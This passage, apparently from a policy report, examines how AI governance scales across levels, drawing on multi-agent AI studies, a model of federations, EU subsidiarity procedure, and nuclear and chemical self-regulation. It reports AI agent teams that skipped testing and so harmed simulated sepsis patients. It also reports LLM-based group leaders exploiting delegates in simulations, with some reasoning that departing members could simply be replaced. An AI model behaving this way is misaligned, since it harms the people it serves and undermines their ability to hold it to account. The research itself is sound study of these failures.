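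Requiring larger majorities is of limited help. If a share *p* of the voters accepts each of two conditions, the share that accepts both may be as low as 2*p* − 1, so *p* must exceed 75% to guarantee that more than half accept both. With *n* conditions, *p* must exceed 1 − 1/(2*n*), which is 95% for a checklist of ten. Requiring such majorities in a federation would let a few members block almost anything.

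Each item on a safety checklist can win a comfortable majority even when most voters think the product as a whole should stay off the market, which is a milder version of what Plex feared.

### Responsibility in a team of AI agents

Groups combine their work by dividing tasks as well as by voting. When they divide a task, they can miss a danger that no single part covers. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Aligning AI Teams* by comparing single AI agents with teams of agents running on the same model.

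In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They worked from 400 patient records, and the researchers tested each program on 100 more, including 28 patients with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, because catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, which would cost an average of $1,445 per patient even if the other 73 were discharged. Each agent or team therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to save money.

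In each team, a manager split the job into eight parts and eight coders wrote one part each. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only one to five points for the two less capable models.

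Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they discovered fewer of its failures, and they were less likely to try to fix those they found. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the difference fell to about 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and attempted a fix. This is good evidence, though not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them at random.

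The explanation was weaker in another task, where agents built a program to recommend news articles and had to balance page views against misinformation. The teams again did worse, by 3 to 17 points depending on the model, but testing, discovery and attempted fixes accounted for only about 16% of the average gap. Mythos Preview had the largest gap on sepsis but the smallest on this task, so a team's safety on one task may be a poor guide to its safety on another.

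The researchers tried many remedies on the sepsis teams. The gap remained when agents reviewed one another's work, when every coder was told to take personal responsibility for the whole system, and when agents were told to escalate any safety concern to the manager. Agents can escalate only what they notice, and in ordinary teams at least one agent noticed harm to patients in only about 27% of runs.

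Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, raised the score by 26 points on average. Giving every coder a safety specification written by the manager raised it by 15. Together, the two measures raised it by 32, and only this combination worked reliably across models. The specification seems to have made the agents more cautious without making them test more, so the two measures complemented each other. In the clinic example, the national authority's standard resembles the specification, but a body with the power and duty to check the whole would still be needed.

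### When each agent serves someone different

The sepsis teams shared a goal, as the departments of one hospital more or less do, but separate communities often want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents had to share a limited resource. It compared these teams with a single coordinating agent that served every user, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the four settings.

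| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per person | One agent per person, with a remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | Better than one agent for everyone in groups of 4 and 8, but not of 16 |
| Queue for a software release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 97% |
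| Fully booked clinic | Urgent patients seen in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

With the computing budget, many agents did nothing, especially in larger groups. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. The remedy was to add a lead agent that told the others which jobs mattered most. In the software queue, the agents did best when they knew the order of priority and the lead announced which change to drop.

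The clinic had no such lead. Between 17 and 52 agents, one for each caller, competed for appointments in a full calendar, and an urgent patient could get in only if an agent moved somebody else's routine appointment. Many agents instead offered a later date or a place on a waiting list. Paliskara and colleagues then gave every agent the same three instructions: never offer an urgent patient an alternative to a visit that day, act on relevant information even from another caller, and book before ending the call. With these rules, separate agents did better than the single coordinator.

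That is encouraging for subsidiarity, since a clear common rule and local action beat central control. However, the researchers tested the instructions only on the teams, and a coordinator might have improved with them too.

More communication did not reliably help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded 81.0% of the time when they could not message one another and 69.5% when they could. Both groups could read shared patient notes. The fourth setting, group orders and bookings, had a different problem. In at least 94% of completed team runs, the agent placing the order had been sent the key request, for example that one person must eat early because of medication. But the request was in the agent's working context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of runs. Letting only one lead agent place orders helped only about as much as running the scenario again. A check that made the agent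 read its messages before ordering fixed 73% of failed Opus 5 runs, compared with 46% for a rerun.

The problem with the computing budget was a lack of authority, while the group orders went wrong because participants paid too little attention to what others had already said. A federation that appoints a stronger leader after every failure will therefore sometimes fix the wrong problem.

Sharing information can even cause problems. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose one of two services or waited. They could complete eight jobs only if at least six chose one service and two chose the other. With all five models, the agents left capacity unused after seeing the same record of past successes. Giving each agent a different random number reduced the waste. Similarly, if a regulator sends identical advice to every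 clinic, they might all turn to the same backup service at the same time.

### How far this applies to people

Srinivasan and colleagues took the idea of diffused responsibility from research on humans, including bystander experiments from 1968 and a study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. Human institutions are therefore probably vulnerable to it too.

The numbers do not apply to human officials, though. The agents had no careers or reputations to protect, and every member of a sepsis team ran on the same model, which its developer had trained to follow instructions closely. Human officials work together for years, remember who let them down and can be taken to court. Reid and colleagues note that dismissal and liability do not deter AI agents, although older safeguards such as audit trails and separation of duties can work for both people and AI agents.

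So we cannot estimate from the experiments how often a real regulator would miss a dangerous fault. But they do suggest questions to ask about a regulator, such as whether anyone tests the whole system and whether that person has the power to change it. The results will apply more directly if clinics and regulators start using AI agents to write, sort and answer incident reports.

### Layered designs for AI models

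Some researchers want to build the levels into AI systems themselves. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) start from the view that societies hold together by having ways to resolve conflict, and do not need everyone to share the same values. They doubt that one company can decide how a chatbot should behave in every setting, since a comedy writer and a kindergarten teacher need different things from it.

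In one proposal, models form a tree. A base model provider at the root handles fundamental safety, ethical and legal safeguards. Communities and developers copy the base model and adapt the copy to their own norms, or save effort by starting from a copy someone else has already adapted. Governments could add rules at a higher layer, for example by requiring every model's written principles to forbid defamation. Lessons could also travel back towards the root through federated learning, a technique that improves a shared model without collecting each group's private data.

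The tree would make the clinic's problem harder in one respect. The copies develop separately, so correcting the base model would not by itself repair existing ones. The provider or a regulator would have to find those copies and persuade their owners to update them.

Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, would spread control further. Their subject is AI that helps people live well, beyond avoiding harm. They want many institutions to shape several base models, so that no single set of values dominates from the start. Local groups and professional bodies would form cooperatives that write their norms into add-on modules, and other organisations would sell ready-made ones. For instance, a parent might buy a homeschooling module from an educational charity. Conflicts between agents that follow different norms would go to arbitration, and shared technical protocols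 would let the agents work together.

Both designs draw on Ostrom's idea of polycentric governance, but neither builds basic safety from the bottom up. Leibo and colleagues leave it with the base model provider. Laukkonen and colleagues concede that safety work can arguably survive "some degree of centralized, top-down endeavor", but argue that a central definition of the good life would end in paternalism or worse. Their case for local control is therefore much stronger for values and manners than for faults like the one the imagined clinic found.

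The designs are least developed for cases where local norms become dangerous. Leibo and colleagues ask whether a base model provider should stop an extremist network from instructing its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, and answer that this will depend on the circumstances and the law. They suggest involving the public in writing a policy on acceptable changes, and expect people to be working on the problem for a long time. Laukkonen and colleagues rely more on the freedom to copy a system, change it and leave. This protects only people who can leave, so it would not protect children in a closed sect.

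## What keeps a higher level answerable to the groups below it

When clinics form a federation to test an AI assistant they all use, they split the cost and give some control to the body that runs the federation. One check on that body is the threat that a badly treated clinic will leave. As the federation grows, each clinic pays less, but the threat weakens because losing one clinic out of three hundred matters far less to the federation than losing one out of three.

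### A model of joining and leaving

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models this tension mathematically. Each group has a centre, which makes the decisions, and delegates, who accept them. All members, including the centre, share a fixed cost equally. The centre can also exploit a delegate, for example by moving that clinic's cases to the back of the testing queue and using the time for its own cases.

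| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| κ | Cost of running the group for one round | 60 |
| m | Number of members, including the centre | Varies |
| ℓ | Cost to each delegate, per round, of giving up control | 20 |
| d | Amount per round that the centre takes from an exploited delegate | 1 |
| α | Probability that an exploited delegate notices and leaves at the next opportunity | 0.8 |
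| δ | Probability that the arrangement continues after each round | 0.9 |
| L | Number of rounds before members may leave | 5 or 10 |

A clinic on its own pays κ per round. In a fairly run group of m members it pays κ/m + ℓ, so joining is worthwhile when m ≥ κ/(κ − ℓ). In the example this threshold is 60/40, or 1.5, so the smallest viable group has two members. If ℓ were as large as κ, no group of any size would be worth joining.

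If the centre exploits one delegate, it gains d in each round until the delegate can leave. Allowing for the chance that the arrangement ends early, the expected gain is d(1 − δ^L)/(1 − δ), which is about 4.10 when L is 5. If the delegate then leaves, the centre's share of the cost rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1) in every later round, an increase of κ/(m(m − 1)).

| Members | Rise in the centre's share if one leaves | Expected loss from exploiting one | Does exploitation pay, for a gain of 4.10? |
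| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 30.00 | 141.72 | No |
| 8 | 1.07 | 5.06 | No |
| 9 | 0.83 | 3.94 | Yes |
| 30 | 0.07 | 0.33 | Yes |

In general, the threat of exit restrains the centre only while

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)).

When L is 5, the right-hand side is about 69.2, so the largest accountable group has eight members (8 × 7 = 56, while 9 × 8 = 72). When L is 10, the right-hand side falls to about 25.7 and the largest accountable group has five members. The group has to be smaller because a longer lock-in gives the centre more rounds to profit before anyone can leave.

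If 30 clinics may leave every five rounds and all want to belong to accountable federations, they need at least four federations, because an accountable federation can have at most eight members. The model implies several centres whenever the population exceeds the largest accountable group and can be divided completely into groups that are both accountable and worth joining. Such a division may not exist. If ℓ rose to 55, a federation would need 12 members to be worth joining, but exit would restrain it only up to eight. The clinics would then have to find another check or stay independent.

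The model takes α as given, but a value of 0.8 makes sense only if there are rival centres. An exploited clinic in a group of eight pays 28.5 per round, which is still less than half of what it would pay alone, so it would be foolish to leave unless it could join another federation. The model also assumes that nobody replaces a member who leaves.

### AI agents with the same incentives

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran five matched pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents based on the language model GPT-6 Luna. In one run of each pair, one agent began as the centre, with all the others as its delegates. In the other run, all agents began independent and could volunteer to lead. Each run had 20 periods of five rounds. The settings made groups of three to seven worthwhile and accountable. Exploited agents always noticed and had to leave at the end of the period, though many later got the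 chance to return.

| Result | Started with one centre | Started independent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Periods with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55 of 100 | 62 of 100 |
| Agents' time spent in groups of 3 to 7 | 24.6% | 29.2% |
| Delegates' time spent under exploitation, after the first period | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Share of the gains from pooling that went to centres | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means the delegates together did worse than if they had all stayed alone. Several centres emerged at some point in all ten runs, but none settled into a stable arrangement. Groups grew, sometimes to 14 members, then lost the delegates they had exploited and formed again.

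The centres could often replace delegates who left, so they kept exploiting those who were certain to leave. GPT-6 Sol, a larger model, was also given 1,988 of the decisions that the Luna centres had faced. It chose to exploit at least one new delegate in 41.8% of cases, compared with 31.8% for Luna. Where only Sol did so, its written explanations were mostly about members returning or being replaced, while Luna's focused on the higher costs that would follow a departure. These explanations may not reveal what actually caused the choices, but they do identify a weakness in exit as a check, which is that a centre with newcomers waiting to join has little reason to fear losing a member.

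The exploitation rates do not estimate how governments behave. Each agent was instructed to maximise its own payoff. Agents could not warn one another about a bad centre, vote it out or take it to court, and they learned of exploitation only when they were its victims. Sol judged situations that Luna had created and never ran a group itself. The apparent advantage of starting independent is only suggestive, because it is based on just five pairs.

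### Making it easier to leave

In the model, α is the probability that an exploited member notices, multiplied by the probability that it then leaves. Suppose clinics notice 80% of the time, but only a quarter of those that notice leave, because they cannot take their records with them. Then α is 0.2, and with the example's five-round lock-in, the largest accountable federation has four members. If moving records became so easy that all the clinics that noticed left, the limit would return to eight.

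Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, is meant to keep platforms answerable to their users by making it easier to leave. Harvard's Ash Center argues that social media platforms are designed to make leaving extremely difficult. The *Utah Digital Choice Act* (2025), which took effect in July 2026, requires these platforms to let users share their posts, contacts and reactions with other services through an open technical standard. The state can fine a company up to $2,500 for each violation. From July 2027, companies must provide a copy of a user's data within five business days of a request.

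The law passed the state's House by 64 votes to 1, but a substitute version of the Utah Legislature's *Data Sharing Amendments* (2026) would have repealed it before it took effect. The legislature amended the law instead. Under one amendment, no company has to accept data from another, so users may be able to leave with their data but find no company that will accept it. Companies can also keep whatever they have inferred about a user.

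Civic AI cites Utah's law as a way to make AI providers compete on how well they treat people. The same reasoning applies to AI, but the legal right covers only social media, so a clinic could not use it to move its test cases and settings from one AI vendor to another. Portability also does not help a clinic notice that its vendor is treating it badly.

Making it easier for clinics to leave a federation can make patients less safe. A clinic might leave because the federation treats it unfairly, but it might also leave to avoid a test it finds expensive. The model includes only harm to members, so a federation that kept its clinics happy by being lenient would count as accountable while patients bore the risk. A legal minimum standard for every federation would help, since a clinic could then leave a bad federation but would still have to meet the standard.

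### Objecting without leaving

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, which means leaving, from voice, which means staying and complaining. The European Union gives national parliaments a formal kind of voice by allowing them eight weeks to object to a draft law on subsidiarity grounds. Each parliament has two votes, and in a parliament with two chambers, each chamber has one.

Objections worth a third of the votes, or 18 out of 54, raise a "yellow card", though a quarter is enough for police and criminal justice matters. The European Commission, the Union's executive, must then review the proposal and give reasons for keeping, changing or withdrawing it. A majority raises an "orange card", which also makes it easier for the European Parliament or the member governments to stop the proposal.

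According to the European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025), national parliaments had raised three yellow cards and no orange cards since 2009. The first, in 2012, was over the right to strike, and the Commission withdrew its proposal. The second, in 2013, was over a European public prosecutor, which 20 countries later created without the rest. Parliaments in 11 countries raised the third, over workers sent temporarily to another country, but it had no effect.

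Formal objections have also become rarer. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counts 14 in 2024, six of them from Sweden, down from a peak of 84 in 2013. Portfolio's *Orbán Viktor és a Fidesz hangos kritikusa volt Brüsszelnek* (2026) reports that parliaments sent the Commission 453 opinions in 2025, but only 18 were formal objections and no proposal drew more than two. Hungary's government was among the loudest critics of Brussels, yet its parliament objected only once that year, to a plan to phase out Russian gas. Slovakia's was the only other parliament to object to the plan.

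A conference of parliamentary committees has proposed lowering the threshold to a quarter. The Commission replied that this would require a treaty change, according to Agence Europe's *Lowering ‘yellow card’ threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change*. A quarter would be 14 votes, but the strongest opposition since 2017 was the eight votes against a proposal on electoral law in 2022. A lower threshold alone would therefore have made little difference in those years.

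A larger problem is that the procedure is only about whether the Union should act at all. Portfolio notes that parliaments more often accept the need for common action but find a proposal too costly, or want more freedom for national authorities. Those complaints are closer to proportionality, and in 2024 the EU's General Court held that the procedure does not cover it. A parliament that wanted minimum European requirements for AI testing but found the proposed ones needlessly burdensome could write to the Commission, though its letter would not count towards a yellow card.

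National parliaments also have little reason to spend scarce time on objections. The European Parliament found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response. It attributes the rarity of yellow cards partly to short deadlines and a cumbersome process, and it wants to give national parliaments 12 weeks instead of eight and let them suggest legislation as well as oppose it. Involving them earlier seems more promising than extending the deadline, because the Commission has already settled most of the draft by the time the review period begins.

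### What courts can add

Courts can bind a central authority that ignores objections, although EU judges have been reluctant to rule that the EU acted at the wrong level. Only two court cases had arisen from the objection procedure by late 2025, according to the European Parliament, and the judges found no breach in either. In 2024 the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul a law on subsidiarity grounds. The law concerned asylum and migration, and the case was still pending when the European Commission published its report in September 2025.

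The Court has been tougher when EU legislators could not show the evidence for a rule. In October 2024, after a challenge by several countries, it struck down a requirement that lorries used for international transport return to their home base every eight weeks. The legislators could not show that they had enough information to judge whether the burden was justified, so the Court did not have to decide whether the rule itself was proportionate. A similar duty to show evidence would require an AI authority to produce the test results or incident reports behind a new requirement. This seems a more useful check than asking judges to pick the right level of government.

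Unlike exit, legal penalties need not weaken as a federation grows. In the model, a court would remove the centre's temptation to exploit the groups below it, at any federation size, if the expected penalty equalled the centre's gain. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues name auditing, reputation and legal sanctions as ways to keep larger groups accountable. Someone still has to detect the exploitation and be able to bring a case.

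### When there is nowhere else to go

A clinic that dislikes its assistant can switch vendors, but this changes little if the new vendor uses the same base model. When only a few companies supply base models, exit may be possible but nearly useless. In the formal model, exit cannot restrain a group of any size if α falls to zero.

The high cost of base models does not solve this problem. A larger shared cost makes each member more valuable, but with a five-round lock-in, quadrupling κ in the example raises the largest accountable group only from eight members to 17. If a million members shared a model that cost a billion dollars, one departure would raise everyone else's share by about a tenth of a cent.

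A commercial company that loses a customer loses the whole fee, whereas the model's centre loses only a slightly better division of the costs. Customers who are free to leave may therefore restrain a company better than the model predicts. But if all providers behave alike, each can replace its unhappy customers with those leaving its rivals, much as the Sol agent expected in the simulations.

Customers can gain some leverage by acting together. In a federation of 30 with the example's values and a five-round lock-in, the centre loses 0.07 per round when one member leaves, far less than the 0.87 needed to deter exploitation. If ten members agreed to leave whenever the centre exploited any one of them, the centre would lose 1.00 when they left, which is enough. A hospital network that bought its AI systems jointly could make a similar threat if it had another supplier or could manage without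 one.

Civic AI also proposes that governments buy only AI systems that outsiders can audit, that work with other products and that citizens' assemblies govern. Governments could also offer a basic public AI service and support open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These measures would increase α by giving people alternatives to switch to. A public provider would still be a centre with power over its users, though, and would need checks of its own.

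In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) go further and treat some advanced AI systems as centres of power. They want checks and balances among people, states, companies and AI systems, modelled on federal constitutions. Their proposal is mostly conceptual, but they make the practical point that regulators tend to focus on how people use a system, when its developer has already made the main design choices. Customers who cannot leave would benefit more from a right to object if they could use it before the developer makes those choices.

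Patients have less leverage than any clinic. If the assistant files a patient's urgent message as routine, the patient has almost no chance of noticing the problem or escaping it, because they may never learn that software sorted the message and have no contract with the vendor to cancel. To be protected, patients need a regulator that inspects the product without waiting for a complaint, and a court that will hear their claims.

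## What fisheries, nuclear plants and chemical firms show about scaling local rules

Villages, cities and industries tried to scale up local rules long before anyone proposed doing so for AI, and researchers have measured some of the results. Most of the evidence concerns fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Less of it covers nuclear power and chemicals, but those industries are more like AI because their companies could seriously harm people who had no say in the rules.

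### Ostrom's principles in 77 cases

In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), Elinor Ostrom described experiments in which anonymous people who could not communicate overused a shared resource. Once they could talk, they took less and earned more as a group, even though nothing enforced their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also challenged the assumption that governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

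Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked Ostrom's eight design principles against 91 later studies. Two people rated each study's support for the principles from 1 to 5, and the lower score stood if they disagreed. The average was 3.73, a little below "moderately supportive". Nine purely theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means that much of the criticism came from argument rather than fieldwork.

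Their second test is more informative. They took 77 cases from the detailed studies and recorded whether each community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed. They also recorded whether each principle was present, leaving a blank where the source was ambiguous or didn't mention it, so each principle has its own subset of cases.

| Principle | Cases with data | Successes where present | Successes where absent | *P* |
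| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitors answer to the users, or are users | 38 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | < 0.0001 |
| Clear boundaries around the group of users | 63 | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) | < 0.0001 |
| Users can help change the rules | 49 | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) | 0.001 |
| Penalties start small and increase | 36 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) | 0.019 |
| Governing bodies form nested levels | 51 | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) | 0.065 |

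Nesting, the principle that matters most for scaling up, had the weakest support. Most of the successful cases had nested levels, but so did 13 of the 20 failures. If nesting made no difference, chance alone would produce an association this strong about one time in fifteen. Only 11 cases lacked nesting, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The numbers are consistent with nesting helping somewhat but falling well short of guaranteeing success.

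Accountable monitoring did far better, and two forests in Nepal illustrate why. In Jylachitti, every household helped pay two guards, and the forest's users supervised them. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and by the end of the study people were starting to take too much timber. The municipality had also banned all harvesting there, even of the leaf litter and fallen twigs villagers had always collected, and few people complied. A stricter rule from a higher level can evidently leave a forest worse protected.

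These are correlations, and the causation can run in the other direction. Cox and colleagues describe a study of 95 Indian forests in which guarded forests were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated. The coders also relied on the original researchers' accounts, and researchers who admire a well-run fishery may be quicker to notice its strengths.

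The larger problem is that Cox and colleagues analysed only community-run systems, and they say they cannot tell whether the principles hold for much bigger ones. They think several plausibly would, including nesting and low-cost ways to settle disputes, but they doubt that communities can solve large environmental problems alone.

### Small and large police departments

Ostrom had earlier tested the common belief that merging the many police departments in American cities would improve the service. Her team compared similar neighbourhoods, some served by a small local department and others by a big-city force, and found that small and medium-sized departments generally served residents better. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, the best size depended on the function. Policing was more efficient where many departments ran patrols but only a few bodies provided radio communications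 and crime laboratories.

Later research makes the case for small departments look weaker. Mendel and Fyfe's *Reforming Police Structures* (2011) reviewed the evidence before Scotland reorganised its police and found no compelling case for any particular size. Public Safety Canada's *A Literature Review on the Amalgamation of Police Services in Canada* notes that departments with fewer than ten officers are more likely to fail because they cannot keep up with rising standards.

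Community policing, which Ostrom's findings supported, did not spread well either. Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2015), in *Re-evaluating community policing in a polycentric system*, conclude from later studies that its widespread adoption was generally ineffective and in many ways unsustainable. They blame the way federal, state and local agencies manoeuvred around one another. If they are right, a practice that works where it was developed can fail once higher levels of government become involved.

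### Nuclear operators that inspect one another

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government ones, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The title of Joseph Rees's history of the episode, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes the utilities' position, since another accident at the worst-run plant could have ended the business for all of them.

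The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, set up after the 2010 spill, studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At the time, INPO inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. Roughly a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were staff from other utilities who joined for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and one or two more on the report.

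INPO then graded the site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, INPO's president privately read out every grade to the chief executives of all 26 utilities. About 40% of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or 4. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting down the plant, which had not happened since the late 1980s.

Financial and legal pressure reinforced the embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer charged lower premiums to plants with better grades. No utility ever left INPO. One that did would have had to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and in practice would have risked losing its cover. INPO also met the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), four times a year and reported serious problems at specific plants to it.

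INPO had power over its members because leaving was so unattractive, which is almost the reverse of a federation that clinics can easily leave. The members kept some control because their own executives sat on INPO's board, and that made it answerable to the utilities. People who lived near a reactor had no comparable say and could not see the grade INPO gave it.

The arrangement showed its strength at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's recovery plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

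Safety indicators improved a great deal. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports figures that INPO's head, James Ellis, gave the oil spill commission in 2010. A typical reactor's output had risen from about 63% of its maximum in the 1980s to 91%. Automatic shutdowns had fallen from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level.

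It is hard to say how much of this INPO caused. Every US nuclear utility belonged, so there were no non-members to compare, and the NRC changed its own methods over the same period. Output is also partly a commercial measure. Still, INPO addressed the practices behind these numbers in great detail, so it probably contributed something.

Critics think the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) relied too heavily on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). According to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the industry resisted government inspection of its management practices, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to INPO's initiatives. *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?*, by the government watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure.

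INPO also missed, or at least failed to stop, dangerous corrosion at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, when INPO was more than 20 years old, workers there found that the corrosion had left only a thin layer of metal holding back the reactor's cooling water. Lochbaum (2017) writes that a breach could have caused a worse accident than Three Mile Island, and that managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection because of cost and pressure to restart the reactor.

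### Chemical firms without sanctions

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian companies developed a safety programme called Responsible Care, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1989. Members accepted ten principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required firms to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each firm assessed itself once a year, no outsider had to check the results, and the association had expelled no firm for falling short.

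In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) compared members with non-members, using emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that one pound of the most toxic substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the least toxic. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and type of product, and classed a plant as dirty for its kind if it emitted more than predicted.

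Dirtier firms were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members also improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. A stricter analysis, which compared each firm with itself over time, found no significant difference, but few firms joined or left after 1990, which limited what this analysis could detect. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not speed up its members' progress.

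The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. Members could therefore credit Responsible Care with real reductions, although firms outside it were cutting emissions at least as fast. King and Lenox suggest, more charitably, that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members and pushed them to improve. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly and so looked worse than they were.

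King and Lenox's main explanation is opportunism. A shared label makes firms look alike, so a heavy polluter can join to hide among cleaner ones, and any member can adopt the codes without carrying them out. The firms' problem also differed from a fishery's, because pollution hurt them mainly by damaging a shared reputation, which King and Lenox call a "reputational" commons. A trade association can repair a reputation with publicity, but publicity cannot restore fish stocks.

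The association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, tightened the rules. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), a defender of the programme answered the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Basta, writing in the trade press, describes compliance and auditing as mandatory. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox played a direct role in the reform. Their data end in 1996, so they show how the programme performed without outside checks but not whether certification reduced emissions.

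### What the successful schemes had, and who has it in AI

INPO and the early Responsible Care programme differed on five conditions. The table compares these conditions with those facing the companies that build the most capable AI models and those facing individual AI users.

| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms before certification | Leading AI developers | Individual AI users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
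| Visible behaviour | Outside teams spent two weeks on site | Firms assessed themselves | Outsiders can test released models but see little of training or internal use | Mostly private |
| Few members | 26 | 130 to 160, in an industry of about 1,500 | A handful | Millions |
| Shared reputation | One accident threatened every plant | Shared, but publicity could repair it | Partly shared | Hardly any |
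| Sanctions | Higher premiums, lost jobs, shutdown | Expulsion, never used | No common penalty comparable to INPO's | A provider can close an account |
| Regulator in reserve | Could close a plant | Did not enforce the codes | Depends on the country | Ordinary law, after the event |

Two industries that differ in five ways are too few to show which condition mattered most. The fisheries and forests add some support for monitoring and weaker support for sanctions. Separate evidence supports the need for a regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Four years later, after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly misjudged the housing market, the SEC's chairman ended the programme and called it "fundamentally flawed". The oil spill commission cites this case to argue that self-policing can supplement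 government oversight but cannot replace it.

The small number of advanced AI developers favours self-regulation. Garrido-Merchán points out that only a handful of firms and states can afford the computing clusters that train the most advanced models. Secrecy and competition are much greater obstacles, and Ellis considers these factors decisive. His *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (2015) lists reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. Nuclear utilities used essentially identical technology, had no trade secrets to protect, and competed little because each served its own region.

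AI companies sell to the same customers and guard their methods closely. An engineer on loan from a rival would have the expertise to inspect a company well, but could also take its methods back to the rival. Permanent staff or government inspectors could do the job instead, but attracting qualified people would require salaries close to the industry's. INPO could offer such salaries partly because it was not bound by a public agency's budget limits.

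Competition also makes a shared reputation matter less to AI companies. If one company's model causes a scandal, its rivals may suffer from public anger at AI, but they may also gain its customers, which nuclear utilities could not do after another utility's accident. Several AI companies have published safety policies, but each company writes its own policy and judges its own compliance, which looks more like the early Responsible Care than like INPO.

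Individual users meet almost none of the conditions. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined OpenClaw, an ecosystem of AI agents that people run for themselves. It had more than two million monthly users, and more than 770,000 agents had registered on an associated social network, though only about 12% of those were active. Ruan compared the ecosystem with a checklist of 64 functions that a working society needs and found at most 19% of them, with almost no active governance. The checklist comes from one sociological theory, and a different theory would give a different percentage. But attackers did circulate 1,184 malicious add-ons, and INPO-style inspectors could not have visited everyone who might install them. Checks on the shared registry of add-ons would reach far more users than any agreement among users.

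Hospitals and other professional users are in a better position than either group. A region has a limited number of hospitals, they already have insurers and regulators, and staff from one could inspect another's AI systems without learning much of commercial value. If any part of AI can have something like INPO soon, it is probably these professional users. Such a body would still have no power over the companies that train base models.

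### When the damage is sudden or hidden

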